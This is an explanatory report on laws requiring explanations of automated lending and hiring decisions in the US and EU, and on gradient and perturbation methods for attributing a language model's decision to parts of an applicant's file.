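Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, that the department revised the draft in October and the attorney general adopted rules on 19 November. He describes the 30-day disclosure as an explanation of the tool's role, which the statute itself requires. It is unclear from his account whether the adopted rules kept the August wording on principal reasons. If they did, an employer needs accurate reasons for every rejection that a covered system influences. Otherwise, it needs the principal factors only when an applicant asks for a review.

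The adopted rules presume that a score influenced a decision if the employer looked at it before or while deciding. Staney cites the rules' example of a hiring manager who interviews candidates, studies their work samples and also sees their AI scores. That manager can probably rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review, but a manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot.

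Business groups had objected to an earlier version of this presumption. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that it confused correlation with causation, because a reviewer may reach the same conclusion as the software on independent grounds. The objection also shows a limit of token attribution, which explains the model's score but not how much weight the manager gave it. If the manager rejected someone for a poor work sample, a letter listing the top-ranked words from their résumé would give the wrong reasons, even if the attribution was accurate about the model.

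An employer has 10 days to confirm a request for human review and 45 days to finish it, and AI "may not assist" in the review. This could be a problem because the reviewer needs the principal factors behind the score and, for a language model, will probably need software to find them. An attribution calculated when the model scored the applicant looks more like a record of the decision than help with the review. Using a second language model to summarise the attribution for the reviewer would be harder to defend.

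Rejected applicants cannot sue under the Colorado law. Staney reports that only the attorney general can enforce it, and that employers have 60 days to correct a violation. He also writes that a court order in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI has put enforcement on hold. But the compliance company KPA describes the April 2026 order as blocking the original 2024 law, which the legislature has since replaced, so the order may not protect employers under the new one.

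### When a federal notice is enough

Colorado's statute lets lenders use the adverse action notice they already send under federal law (ECOA and, where it applies, the FCRA) instead of sending a second letter, provided the notice also meets Colorado's requirements. The lender can add a brief statement that an automated system materially influenced the decision and tell the applicant how to get more information or exercise their rights.

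Under the August draft, the federal notice would have to explain how to find out about the system and its data and how to use the Colorado rights, and the lender would have to send it within 30 days of the decision. The American Financial Services Association's *AFSA Comment Letter Colorado ADMT Proposed Rules* (2026) welcomed these standards on behalf of lenders. The draft did not repeat the requirement of principal reasons for these notices, presumably because ECOA already gives applicants a right to those reasons.

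The draft extended this shortcut to employers, for whom it made less sense. Read literally, it would have let an employer explain less if it had bought a consumer report. In one of the draft's examples, an employer uses a covered system and a consumer report to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interviews. The other 77 get FCRA notices with the extra Colorado information, and the employer owes them no separate disclosure. But an FCRA notice contains no reasons for a rejection. In another example, an employer denies a software developer a promotion based on her performance scores and a technical test, and has to give those as the principal reasons.

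### Access, notice and bias audits elsewhere

California's privacy rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the rules let people ask how a system processed their information to generate its output, what the output was and how the business used it. The answers could come close to a statement of reasons, but the applicant has to ask for them.

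The California rules also apply less widely than Colorado's. They exempt businesses below certain size thresholds, and they cover a system only if it makes the decision without human involvement. They therefore don't cover a system if a recruiter understands its score, considers it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the outcome. Colorado presumes that the score mattered if the same recruiter looked at it. California generally requires businesses to offer an opt-out or a human appeal, but not for a hiring tool that only assesses ability to do the job and works without unlawful discrimination.

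According to the law firm Seyfarth, California's civil rights rules, in force since October 2025, clarify that existing employment discrimination law applies to automated systems. They do not give rejected applicants a right to reasons.

Since January 2026, Illinois employers have had to tell applicants and workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion, and they may not use it in ways that discriminate. Under an older Illinois law, employers that use AI to analyze video interviews must explain before the interview how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it evaluates. That explanation is the same for every candidate, so an employer can write it without knowing why the system rejected any of them.

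New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year, and to publish a summary of the results. Employers must also tell candidates at least ten business days in advance that they will use the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, or how highly it scores them, which requires the outcomes for each group but not token attributions. This comparison might show that a tool selects women at 70 per cent of the rate for men, but it cannot explain why the tool rejected a particular woman.

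### The Workday case

The best-known American lawsuit over hiring software, *Mobley v. Workday*, concerns discrimination. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023 after being rejected for more than 100 jobs with employers that he said used its screening tools. In July 2024, a federal district court in California allowed much of his case to proceed, holding that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if, as he alleged, they had delegated screening to its software. In May 2025, the court gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

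The lawsuit does not claim a right to reasons, and a win for Mobley would not create one. It shows how little evidence an applicant may have without them. Mobley alleged that one rejection reached him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had read his application. The ruling on agency could still affect explanations indirectly, because a vendor that may itself be liable has more reason to keep evidence of how its software scored each applicant. People who sue can demand that evidence even where no law required the employer to give reasons in the rejection letter.

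## What explanation does European law require?

People in the European Union have a broader right to an explanation than Americans do. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people who are turned down for a loan or a job can ask for an explanation of certain automated decisions, in hiring as well as lending. The Court of Justice of the European Union gave the leading judgment on what the explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a phone contract worth ten euros a month.

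Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The preamble's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. A company may make such decisions only if a contract with the person requires it, legislation authorises it or the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

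Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to be told the significance and likely consequences of the processing. Neither article mentions a right to an explanation, which appears only in the preamble. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) describes a long disagreement among scholars over whether the GDPR contained such a right.

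### When a score counts as a decision

Many lenders buy a score from a credit bureau and then decide for themselves whether to lend. In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit bureau. It held that the bureau itself makes an automated decision when it calculates the probability that someone will pay, if the lender "draws strongly" on that number when deciding whether to offer a contract.

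A vendor whose language model scores applicants could be in SCHUFA's position. If a bank employee signs every refusal but rarely departs from the score, the vendor may owe the applicant an explanation. The duty would probably not apply to a model that only drafts the refusal letter.

The applicant must still identify an actual decision. In June 2026, Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), heard the case of a man whose credit score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. The data protection authority had ordered the credit bureau to explain its logic, and a lower court had upheld the order because companies rely on such scores. The higher court overturned that ruling because nobody had established that the score led to a particular decision about him. In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a Bavarian regional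 court made this easier to prove by presuming that a company which pays for a score is decisively influenced by it, unless someone shows otherwise.

### The ten-euro phone contract

An Austrian mobile operator refused a contract to a customer, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing too low. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". Despite the refusal, the score it disclosed to her suggested that her credit was very good.

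An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained enough, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK went back to court, where an expert listed what Dun & Bradstreet should hand over: the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted a year of other scores so that she could check the company's account.

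The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result, but it did not adopt the expert's list. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, and the system's complexity does not excuse it from doing so.

The words "actually applied" matter because Dun & Bradstreet's account did not fit what had happened to CK. The Court held that if the profiling behind the refusal differed from what the company had described, the company had to explain the difference. Likewise, a bank that used a language model could not meet the duty with a plausible account of how lenders usually treat late payments if its model had responded to something else.

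The right to an explanation is meant to let people understand the reasons for a decision before they contest it. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation would be enough. A language model's weights would clearly fail this test, and a separate score for each of several hundred tokens might fail it too, even if every score were accurate.

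The Court suggested that the Austrian court could accept a simpler explanation as sufficient, one telling CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This guidance was for one kind of profiling, so national courts are free to ask for more. The judgment's English text also requires that people be able to understand which of their data the company used. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The press release is not binding, but a German administrative court has since applied the longer wording, according to a summary by the chamber of commerce IHK Saarland.

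A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests case by case. The Court therefore rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access where it would reveal a business secret. A bank could still argue that token attributions expose too much about its model, but the authority or court would decide.

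### What regulators and courts have asked for since

Within two weeks, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), told the trade body for credit agencies in a letter that it expected explanations to meet a high standard. It said that general descriptions of scoring would probably not suffice and that the explanation had to concern the individual's own case. Some courts had previously accepted less. Górski recounts that an Amsterdam appeal court required only the overall weights that a system applied across all cases.

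In September 2025, the Datenschutzbehörde applied the judgment to a man who had tried to switch energy supplier. He received a welcome email and a rejection within a minute. The supplier had rejected him because of a score from the credit bureau KSV1870. The bureau later told him which variables it used and said that each could have a positive, negative or neutral effect. The authority found this worthless as an explanation because no other effect is possible. It ordered the bureau and the supplier to disclose the specific data and the statistical principles behind the score, and to explain how much each input mattered and how it influenced the result. Both could appeal the decision.

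A table of token contributions would supply the sizes that KSV1870 left out. But the authority also held that the bureau's automated scoring was itself unlawful, because the bureau had neither a contract with the man nor his consent, and no explanation could fix that. The energy supplier could rely on the exception for contracts, because it received at least 6,000 applications a month and would have needed about 18 full-time employees to check them by hand. A vendor that scores applicants with a language model could, like the bureau, be unable to rely on that exception.

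The Administrative Court of Wiesbaden ruled similarly on explanations in late 2025. SCHUFA had given a woman seeking a 5,000-euro loan a score of 85.96 per cent. The bank treated this as a sign of high risk, although she had no record of missed payments. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the court required SCHUFA to rank the factors by their influence on her score and explain how changes to individual data would alter it, but let SCHUFA keep its formula secret. The court gave permission to appeal.

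Vague answers can also lead to fines. In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company 492,000 euros after it sent boilerplate to people whose credit card applications it had rejected automatically, as datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports. But in April 2025, another Bavarian court, the LG München II (2025), found no duty to explain a scoring algorithm where there was no automated decision under Article 22, and accepted that the company could keep the algorithm secret.

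### Main reasons and changed data

European law requires a company to explain how it used a person's data, so that the person can contest the result, while American credit law requires a lender to name the main reasons for a refusal. A list of token scores comes closer to meeting the American duty, because the lender can name the facts with the highest scores. The list leaves out much of the "procedure" that a European applicant can ask about, such as the instructions in the prompt, the threshold for refusal and whatever happened after the model answered. The Austrian and Wiesbaden rulings bring the European duty somewhat closer to the American one, since both call for an explanation of how much each factor influenced the score.

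The two duties can lead to different answers for the same person. In the invented loan file, the late payment added 0.8 to the decision score of 0.69, and the job contract that ends in March added 0.6. Suppose, for simplicity, that correcting either fact would lower the score by exactly that amount:

| Change to the file | Decision score | Bank that refuses above 0 | Bank that refuses above −0.5 |
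|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | Refused | Refused |
| No late payment | −0.11 | Approved | Refused |
| Permanent job contract | 0.09 | Refused | Refused |
| Both changes | −0.71 | Approved | Approved |

An American lender would probably give both facts as reasons for the refusal, whichever threshold it used. The first bank could tell a European applicant that she would have got the loan without the late payment. The second would have to tell her that neither change alone would have been enough. At both banks, a permanent contract would have made no difference by itself, even though her contract was one of the main reasons. If the "result" is the score and not the refusal, as it can be for a credit bureau, a permanent contract would have changed it at both banks.

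The Court's remark about changed data favours perturbation methods, which alter the file, run the model again and record the new score. Gradient methods estimate the model's sensitivity from the original file without testing a changed one. But not every perturbation result would be enough. The Court referred to a variation in personal data, so changing "45 days late" to "5 days late" is closer to what it had in mind than deleting the sentence. Some methods average the effects of many deletions, and the applicant can't tell from an average what would have happened under any one change.

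### Two newer rights to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's "main elements". It applies to most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment and credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

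The right covers decisions made "on the basis of" the system's output, so it could help a job applicant whom a recruiter rejected after seriously considering a model's score. The GDPR right might not help that applicant, because a person took part in the decision. "Main elements" also seems closer to the "principal reasons" in American law than to the GDPR's "logic involved", although no court has to follow that reading. Metikos and Ausloos argue in *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* that disputes over the GDPR right raise important questions about how to interpret this one.

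Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. Górski argues that this excludes credit scoring, because the new Consumer Credit Directive has its own provision. Under Article 18(8) of the directive, borrowers can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of a creditworthiness assessment, including the logic of any automated processing and its effect on the decision. This right applies whenever the assessment involves automated processing, even if an employee makes the final decision. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), these rules have applied since 20 November 2026. The directive also limits assessments to relevant and necessary information about a borrower's finances. An attribution showing that a women's association raised the decision score could therefore be evidence that the lender had broken that rule.

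It is unclear whether Article 86 already applies. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 86 is in a different chapter, on enforcement and remedies, which suggests that the delay does not affect it. But the right applies only if a system is high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems are in the same chapter as the postponed duties. An employer could argue that no system is high-risk for the purposes of Article 86 until those rules apply.

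### Can technical explanations satisfy these rights?

Legal scholars were divided even before the judgment. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), researchers showed legal experts several technical explanations of a credit decision and could not conclude that any of them complied with the GDPR. The experts' views depended largely on whether an explanation would help people exercise their rights. The Court of Justice later adopted a similar purpose.

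Górski is more hostile to technical explanations, which he calls a "regulatory fiction" that complies with the law on paper but tells applicants little they can use. He cites earlier research, some of it his own, in which people saw text that highlighted the words that had most influenced a classifier and were unsure what to make of it. Token attribution produces much the same display. He wants lenders to justify their decisions instead by giving the facts, the relevant rules and an argument that connects them. He points out that nobody asks a judge which neurons fired. A good justification would be easier to read, but a lender can write a respectable one for a refusal that its model reached on other grounds. CK had already received an account that did not match her refusal, and the Court required an explanation of the procedure "actually applied". A justification would therefore need to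 be supported by some evidence about the model.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong. In one of their examples, an applicant has been refused a loan. LIME, a perturbation method that fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case, indicates that asking for a larger loan would improve her chances, which she finds absurd. The paper proves that even if she is right and the formula fits closely enough, this shows only that the model's estimate is wrong somewhere near her file. Her refusal may still be correct. Explanations that give the nearest approved file do slightly better because they can reveal a wrong decision near her file, but it may not be the decision in her case.

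They identify three kinds of evidence that would justify reversing a refusal: evidence that equally good models disagree about the applicant, evidence that the lender has her data wrong, and new facts she can supply that outweigh the old ones. In their view, providing the usual technical explanations is not an adequate effort to comply with the right to contest.

That conclusion rests on a stricter standard than the Court set. The Court wants people to understand the reasons for a decision before they contest it, but it did not require the explanation to prove their case. An attribution can also lead an applicant to the second kind of evidence. If the late payment contributed most, she knows to check whether the payment was really 45 days late. The proofs concern mistaken predictions, so they do not rule out a complaint that the bank used information it should have ignored, such as the women's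 association.

Freiesleben and colleagues also propose letting applicants test the model themselves with a limited number of changed inputs. They argue that the GDPR can support such a right, but acknowledge that it could expose proprietary information. A bank that already runs perturbation tests would have most of the necessary software, and an applicant who disputed the late payment could see what her score would have been without it.

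## How do gradient and perturbation attributions work on a language model?

Gradient methods use the model's weights to calculate the slope of the decision score, while perturbation methods change the applicant's file and run the model again. Both involve choices that affect the result, such as what to compare the file with. A bank's level of access to the model determines which methods it can use.

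### Gradient methods

A neural network has no scorecard coefficients, but at any particular input it has a slope for each input number, which is the rate at which the output changes as that number increases slightly. Gradient times input uses this slope in place of the coefficient:

$$A_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Here *f* is the model's output and *x*ᵢ is one of its input numbers. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls this a reasonable starting point but shows that it can miss an input that mattered. Suppose a model adds 0.05 to its score for each day a payment is late, up to a maximum of 1.5 at 30 days. If a payment is 45 days late, one more day would not change the score, so the slope is zero. The late payment therefore gets a contribution of zero, although it raised the score by 1.5.

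Gradient times input can also overcount contributions when inputs interact. For example, the function *f* = *x*₁*x*₂ has an output of 6 at (2, 3). The slope is 3 for *x*₁ and 2 for *x*₂, so gradient times input gives 2 × 3 = 6 for *x*₁ and 3 × 2 = 6 for *x*₂. The contributions add up to 12, twice the output.

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to solve both problems. The method starts from a reference input *x′*, moves in a straight line to the actual input, and uses the average slope along the way:

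$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For the product, with (0, 0) as the reference, the point a fraction α of the way along the line is (2α, 3α). The slope for *x*₁ is 3α, which averages 1.5, so its contribution is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The slope for *x*₂ is 2α, which averages 1, so its contribution is 3 × 1 = 3. For the late payment, the slope is 0.05 over the first 30 of the 45 days and zero after that. The average slope is 1/30, and multiplying it by 45 gives the full 1.5.

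The contributions in both examples add up to the change in the output. This is true in general for integrated gradients, a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i A_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

If *f* is the decision score, the contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference's score, which was 1.3 in the earlier table.

Software approximates the average using a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to bring the total within 5 per cent of the true difference, although they used up to 1,000 for a translation model. Their approximation gives 3.15 for each number in the product with 20 points, and 3.01 with 300. A bank can detect this error by checking the total, but a correct total does not prove that the bank chose a sensible reference or that the largest contributions belong to the facts the model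 relied on.

### From embeddings to tokens

Gradient methods require inputs that can vary smoothly, but tokens are discrete, with nothing halfway between "late" and "early". The methods therefore work on each token's embedding, the list of numbers into which the model first converts the token. They calculate a contribution for each number in the list, which often has thousands, and add up the contributions to get one score for the token.

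Suppose a small model represents each token with three numbers, and the numbers for "late" contribute +0.5, −0.2 and +0.1. The token's score is their sum, +0.4. Some software adds up the absolute values instead, which gives 0.8. That figure shows in some sense how much the token mattered, but not whether it pushed towards refusal or approval, and the scores would no longer add up to the gap between the two files.

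### Reference inputs

The same model and input can produce different contributions if the reference changes. Moving the reference for the product from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the output is 1, changes the integrated gradients from 3 and 3 to 2 and 3. They still sum to the rise in output, which is now 5 instead of 6.

For text models, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference whose embeddings are all zeros. No actual text has such embeddings, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is a natural stand-in for "no information". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists other options, including an average input, inputs drawn from the training data, and a paraphrase of the sentence.

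A bank could also use a file that it would approve. This is closer to Regulation B's comparison with applicants who just passed, but it is awkward for text because the two files have to line up token by token. Two files that differed only in "45 days late" and "5 days late" would line up, but they wouldn't if the approved file had two more sentences. Even when the files align, the line between two embeddings passes through points that represent no word, so the method averages slopes at inputs that the model would never receive in practice.

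Sarpong and Commey conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and they want anyone who reports attributions to state the reference and the other choices behind them. A bank following this advice would record the reference for each refusal, because nobody could later reproduce the attributions without it.

### Removing one fact at a time

Perturbation methods are easier to follow on a loan file. Take the applicant from the earlier examples and a different model, whose decision score rises by these amounts when the file contains the following facts:

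| Facts in the file | Increase in the decision score |
|---|---|
| Neither the late payment nor the ending contract | 0 |
| Late payment only | 1.5 |
| Ending contract only | 0.5 |
| Both | 3.0 |

The volunteer work adds nothing in any combination. The two problems together add 1.0 more than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because a recent late payment is more worrying if the applicant's income may stop in March.

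Leave-one-out removes each fact in turn from the complete file and records how far the score falls. Without the late payment, the increase drops from 3.0 to 0.5, so the late payment gets 2.5. Without the contract, it drops to 1.5, so the contract gets 1.5. The volunteer work gets 0. The results add up to 4.0, more than the total increase of 3.0, because removing either the late payment or the contract also removes the extra 1.0 that depends on both, so leave-one-out counts it twice.

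The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids this by adding the facts one at a time in every possible order and averaging what each one contributes. If the late payment comes before the contract, it adds 1.5 and the contract then adds another 1.5. If the contract comes first, it adds 0.5 and the late payment adds 2.5. The averages are 2 for the late payment and 1 for the contract, with 0 for the volunteer work, and they add up to 3.0. For *n* facts, the general formula is:

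$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here *N* is the set of all facts, *S* is a set of facts already in the file, and *v*(*S*) is the score with only those facts present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the facts in *S* come before fact *i*.

The Shapley value splits the extra 1.0 equally between the late payment and the contract. This split is a convention, and another method whose attributions add up to the same total may divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function equal to the smaller of its two inputs, at the point (1, 3) with (0, 0) as the reference. Integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to the first input, because increasing the second makes no difference anywhere along the line between the two points. The Shapley value assigns half to each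 input. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". If a bank had to name a single principal reason, integrated gradients would identify one, while the Shapley value would give a tie.

Repetition is a more serious problem for leave-one-out. Suppose the loan file and an attached credit report both mention the late payment, and either mention is enough to add 2 to the score. Removing one mention leaves the other, so leave-one-out gives each 0. The Shapley value gives each 1, because whichever comes first adds 2 and the other adds nothing. A bank using leave-one-out would conclude that the late payment had nothing to do with a refusal it may have caused. Removing both mentions together would give the correct total of 2, but the bank's software would have to link them to the same payment.

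### Estimates from fewer model runs

An exact Shapley value requires a score for every combination of passages. Five passages have 32 combinations, but 20 have 1,048,576. One solution is to add the passages one at a time in randomly sampled orders and average how much each passage changes the score. Each order takes about one model run per passage, so 100 orders of 20 passages would take about 2,000 runs.

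Another solution is to delete random sets of passages, record the scores and fit a simple formula to them:

$$\hat{v} = b + \sum_i w_i z_i$$

Here *z* is 1 if a passage is present and 0 if it is missing, and each passage's weight *w* becomes its attribution. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes this as a widely used framework, whose results can be good if the formula predicts the effects of deletions well. The main versions differ in how they choose the deletions and fit the weights:

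- LIME gives more influence to altered files that are close to the original.
- KernelSHAP weights the altered files so that the results approach the Shapley values as the sample grows.
- ContextCite keeps or removes each passage at random and uses lasso regression, which sets small weights to zero.

An unweighted fit to the four combinations in the loan example gives 2 for the late payment and 1 for the contract, the same as the Shapley values. But the fitted formula is off by 0.25 for every combination. For the complete file, it predicts an increase of 2.75, when the true figure is 3.0. These errors occur because a weighted sum cannot represent that the two problems together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

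The two approaches can also disagree. Suppose the file mentions the late payment three times, and any one mention adds 2 while further mentions add nothing. The Shapley value gives each mention about 0.67, which accounts for the full effect of 2. An ordinary linear fit to all eight combinations of kept and removed mentions gives each one 0.5, so the attributions sum to 1.5, a quarter less than the full effect.

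Random deletion can still save a great deal of computation. In one example from *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), the source text had 98 sentences, and the method needed only 32 altered versions to identify the two sentences that mainly accounted for the model's answer. Leave-one-out would have needed 98 versions. The saving depends on most sentences being irrelevant, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found was typical when models summarised news articles or answered questions. If a credit decision depended on a dozen minor facts, the method would need more altered versions, and lasso might leave out some of those facts.

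*AttriBoT* (2024) offers further shortcuts for leave-one-out. One is to test large blocks of text first, then test smaller pieces of only the important blocks. For a file with five paragraphs of ten sentences each, testing every sentence takes 50 altered runs, but testing the paragraphs and then the sentences of one important paragraph takes 15. However, a fact repeated in two paragraphs can make both look unimportant. Another shortcut uses a smaller proxy model to narrow down the passages. A lender would still need to test the remaining passages on the model that made the decision, since the factors that influenced a different model's output are not the "factors actually considered".

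### What to explain, and what to remove

The bank has to choose which of the model's outputs to explain. Many tools explain the probability of the response the model gave, which can mislead when the decision is between two answers. Suppose deleting a sentence makes the model more likely to ask for further information, and halves the probabilities of "deny" and "approve" from 0.66 and 0.33 to 0.33 and 0.165. The log-probability of "deny" falls by 0.69, which suggests that the sentence pushed the model towards denial, but the decision score, which compares the two answers, does not change.

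ContextCite's default output has the same weakness. It uses the log-odds of the response against everything else the model might have written, and those log-odds would fall by about 1.37 in this example. A lender could fit the same formula to the decision score, but would need the probabilities of both words.

The bank must also decide what it means for a fact to be absent. If it deletes the sentence about the late payment, the file contains no information about card payments. If it replaces the sentence with "All card payments were on time", the file contains favorable information, which could lower the score further. Deleting a fact can also count against the applicant. A model may refuse an applicant whose file gives no income, so deleting "3,900 dollars a month" measures the effect of reporting any income as well as the effect of that amount.

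Azime and colleagues computed their token attributions by replacing values with those from other files in their test data. Every American applicant had a different loan number, so the results for that field compare one arbitrary number with others. They do not show what would happen if the bank left the number out, which would probably be more useful for the bank to know.

Replacing facts one at a time can also create implausible people, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of work experience. A bank could instead draw replacements only from applicants who resemble this one in other respects, but it would then have to estimate which facts tend to occur together. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree only when the facts are independent. In loan files they rarely are, because income, age and job history are related.

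Finally, the bank has to choose how much text to delete at a time. Deleting a single token can leave nonsense, such as "One card payment was 45 days in October", and the model's output may then change more because the sentence is broken than because the late payment is gone. Deleting whole sentences, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues mainly do, is safer, but a sentence may contain several facts, only one of which mattered.

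With integrated gradients, the bank can add up token scores to get the score for a whole sentence. Suppose "45 days late" contributes +1.1 and "One" contributes −0.3, because a single late payment is better than several. The sentence then gets +0.8. Leave-one-out scores can't be added in this way. In the loan example, deleting the late payment lowers the model's score by 2.5 and deleting the contract lowers it by 1.5, but deleting both lowers it by only 3.0, rather than 4.0.

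### Models that reason before they answer

All of these methods become harder to apply when a model writes out its reasoning first. Suppose the model writes "The applicant paid a card bill 45 days late" and several more sentences before it answers "deny". If the bank deletes the late payment from the file but leaves the reasoning in place, the payment still appears in the text the model uses to answer. Leave-one-out may therefore give the mention in the file a score near zero.

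Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, measured this effect with a method that traces influence backwards through the network. They gave the open model Qwen3-8B a retrieval task in which they knew which input tokens contained the answer. When the model answered directly, 26 per cent of those tokens ranked in the top tenth of the input by attribution, compared with less than 10 per cent when it reasoned first. The model still answered correctly after reasoning, but more than 90 per cent of the attribution went to the reasoning.

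FlashTrace works backwards in rounds. It first attributes the answer to the file and the reasoning, then attributes the important parts of the reasoning to earlier text, and combines the results. Suppose the first round assigns 4 per cent to the late payment, 6 per cent to the contract and 90 per cent to the reasoning. The second round attributes 40 per cent of that reasoning to the late payment, 20 per cent to the contract, and the rest to earlier reasoning. The late payment's final share is 4 + 0.9 × 40 = 40 per cent, and the contract's is 6 + 0.9 × 20 = 24 per cent. Without the second round, the contract would have seemed more important than the late payment.

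FlashTrace is also fast. Pan and colleagues report that integrated gradients can take more than ten hours to explain 5,000 generated tokens, because the basic approach repeats the calculation for each one. FlashTrace handles the tokens as a group and took under 20 seconds. But its scores are never negative, so it could show that the applicant's income mattered without showing whether it counted for or against her. That is a serious gap for a lender trying to identify the reasons for a refusal.

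*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) runs the model once on the original prompt and once with the tokens of interest replaced by a marker that normally ends a text. Both runs use the same response. For each operation in the network, the method divides the change in its output by the change in its input. It carries these slopes back to the embeddings, multiplies them by the change in each embedding and adds up the results to give each token a positive or negative score. The scores sum to the change in the log-probability of the response.

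For an operation that multiplies two numbers, DeltaTrace uses the average of each number across the two runs. For *x*₁*x*₂, this gives *x*₁ a score of 2 × 1.5 = 3 and *x*₂ a score of 3 × 1 = 3. These scores match those from integrated gradients, and computing them takes two runs and one backward pass. In a test on 16 examples with Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace averaged less than a second per example.

The speed has a drawback. Sundararajan and colleagues objected to older methods of this type because such methods can give different attributions for two networks that always produce the same output. DeltaTrace's rule for products appears to have the same problem. For *x*²*y*, with zero as the reference, it attributes half of the output to *x* if the network squares *x* before multiplying by *y*, but three quarters if the network multiplies *x* by *y* first. A lender with only one model would get repeatable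 results, but they would partly depend on how the model's developers arranged the arithmetic.

The scores also depend on which part of the response they explain. Liang and colleagues usually attribute the whole response, including the reasoning. If the model begins by repeating that the applicant wants 12,000 dollars, masking that amount in the file makes the sentence much less likely, so the amount could receive a high score even if it had no influence on the refusal. Attributing only the final answer avoids this, but the reasoning then stays fixed when the file is masked, which hides the file's influence.

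AttriCoT gives more detail without requiring access to the model's weights. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) split the input and the reasoning into passages, delete each one in turn and measure how the probability of every later passage changes. A bank might learn that the late payment led to a sentence about poor repayment habits, and that this sentence made "deny" more likely. With 20 passages in the file and 40 in the reasoning, the method takes 61 runs, one for each deletion and one for the original. Wei and colleagues tested it on mathematics, science and logic questions, so its value for credit decisions is still unknown.

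These methods hold the model's text fixed, but without the late payment in the file, the model would probably have reasoned differently from the start. Measuring that difference requires generating new reasoning. *Thought Anchors* (2025) does this for individual sentences of reasoning. It has the model continue 100 times from a given sentence, and from one with a different meaning, and compares the final answers. A lender could do the same with a fact by deleting it from the loan file and running the model again from the start. This comes closest to showing how the fact affected the decision, but it takes a lot of compute because every run generates a complete new passage of reasoning.

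### What a lender can run

The methods make very different demands on a lender. For a file with 20 passages, they compare as follows:

| Method | What the lender needs | Approximate number of model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Weights | One forward and one backward |
| Integrated gradients | Weights | Usually 20 to 300, forward and backward |
| FlashTrace, with one extra round | Weights | Equivalent to about two forward |
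| DeltaTrace | Weights | Two forward and one backward |
| Leave-one-out | Output probabilities | 21 |
| Exact Shapley values | Output probabilities | 1,048,576 |
| LIME, KernelSHAP or ContextCite | Output probabilities | As many as the lender chooses, often dozens or hundreds |
| AttriCoT, with 40 passages of reasoning | Probabilities for text that the lender supplies | 61 |
| Deleting each passage and rerunning 100 times | Answers only | 2,100 |

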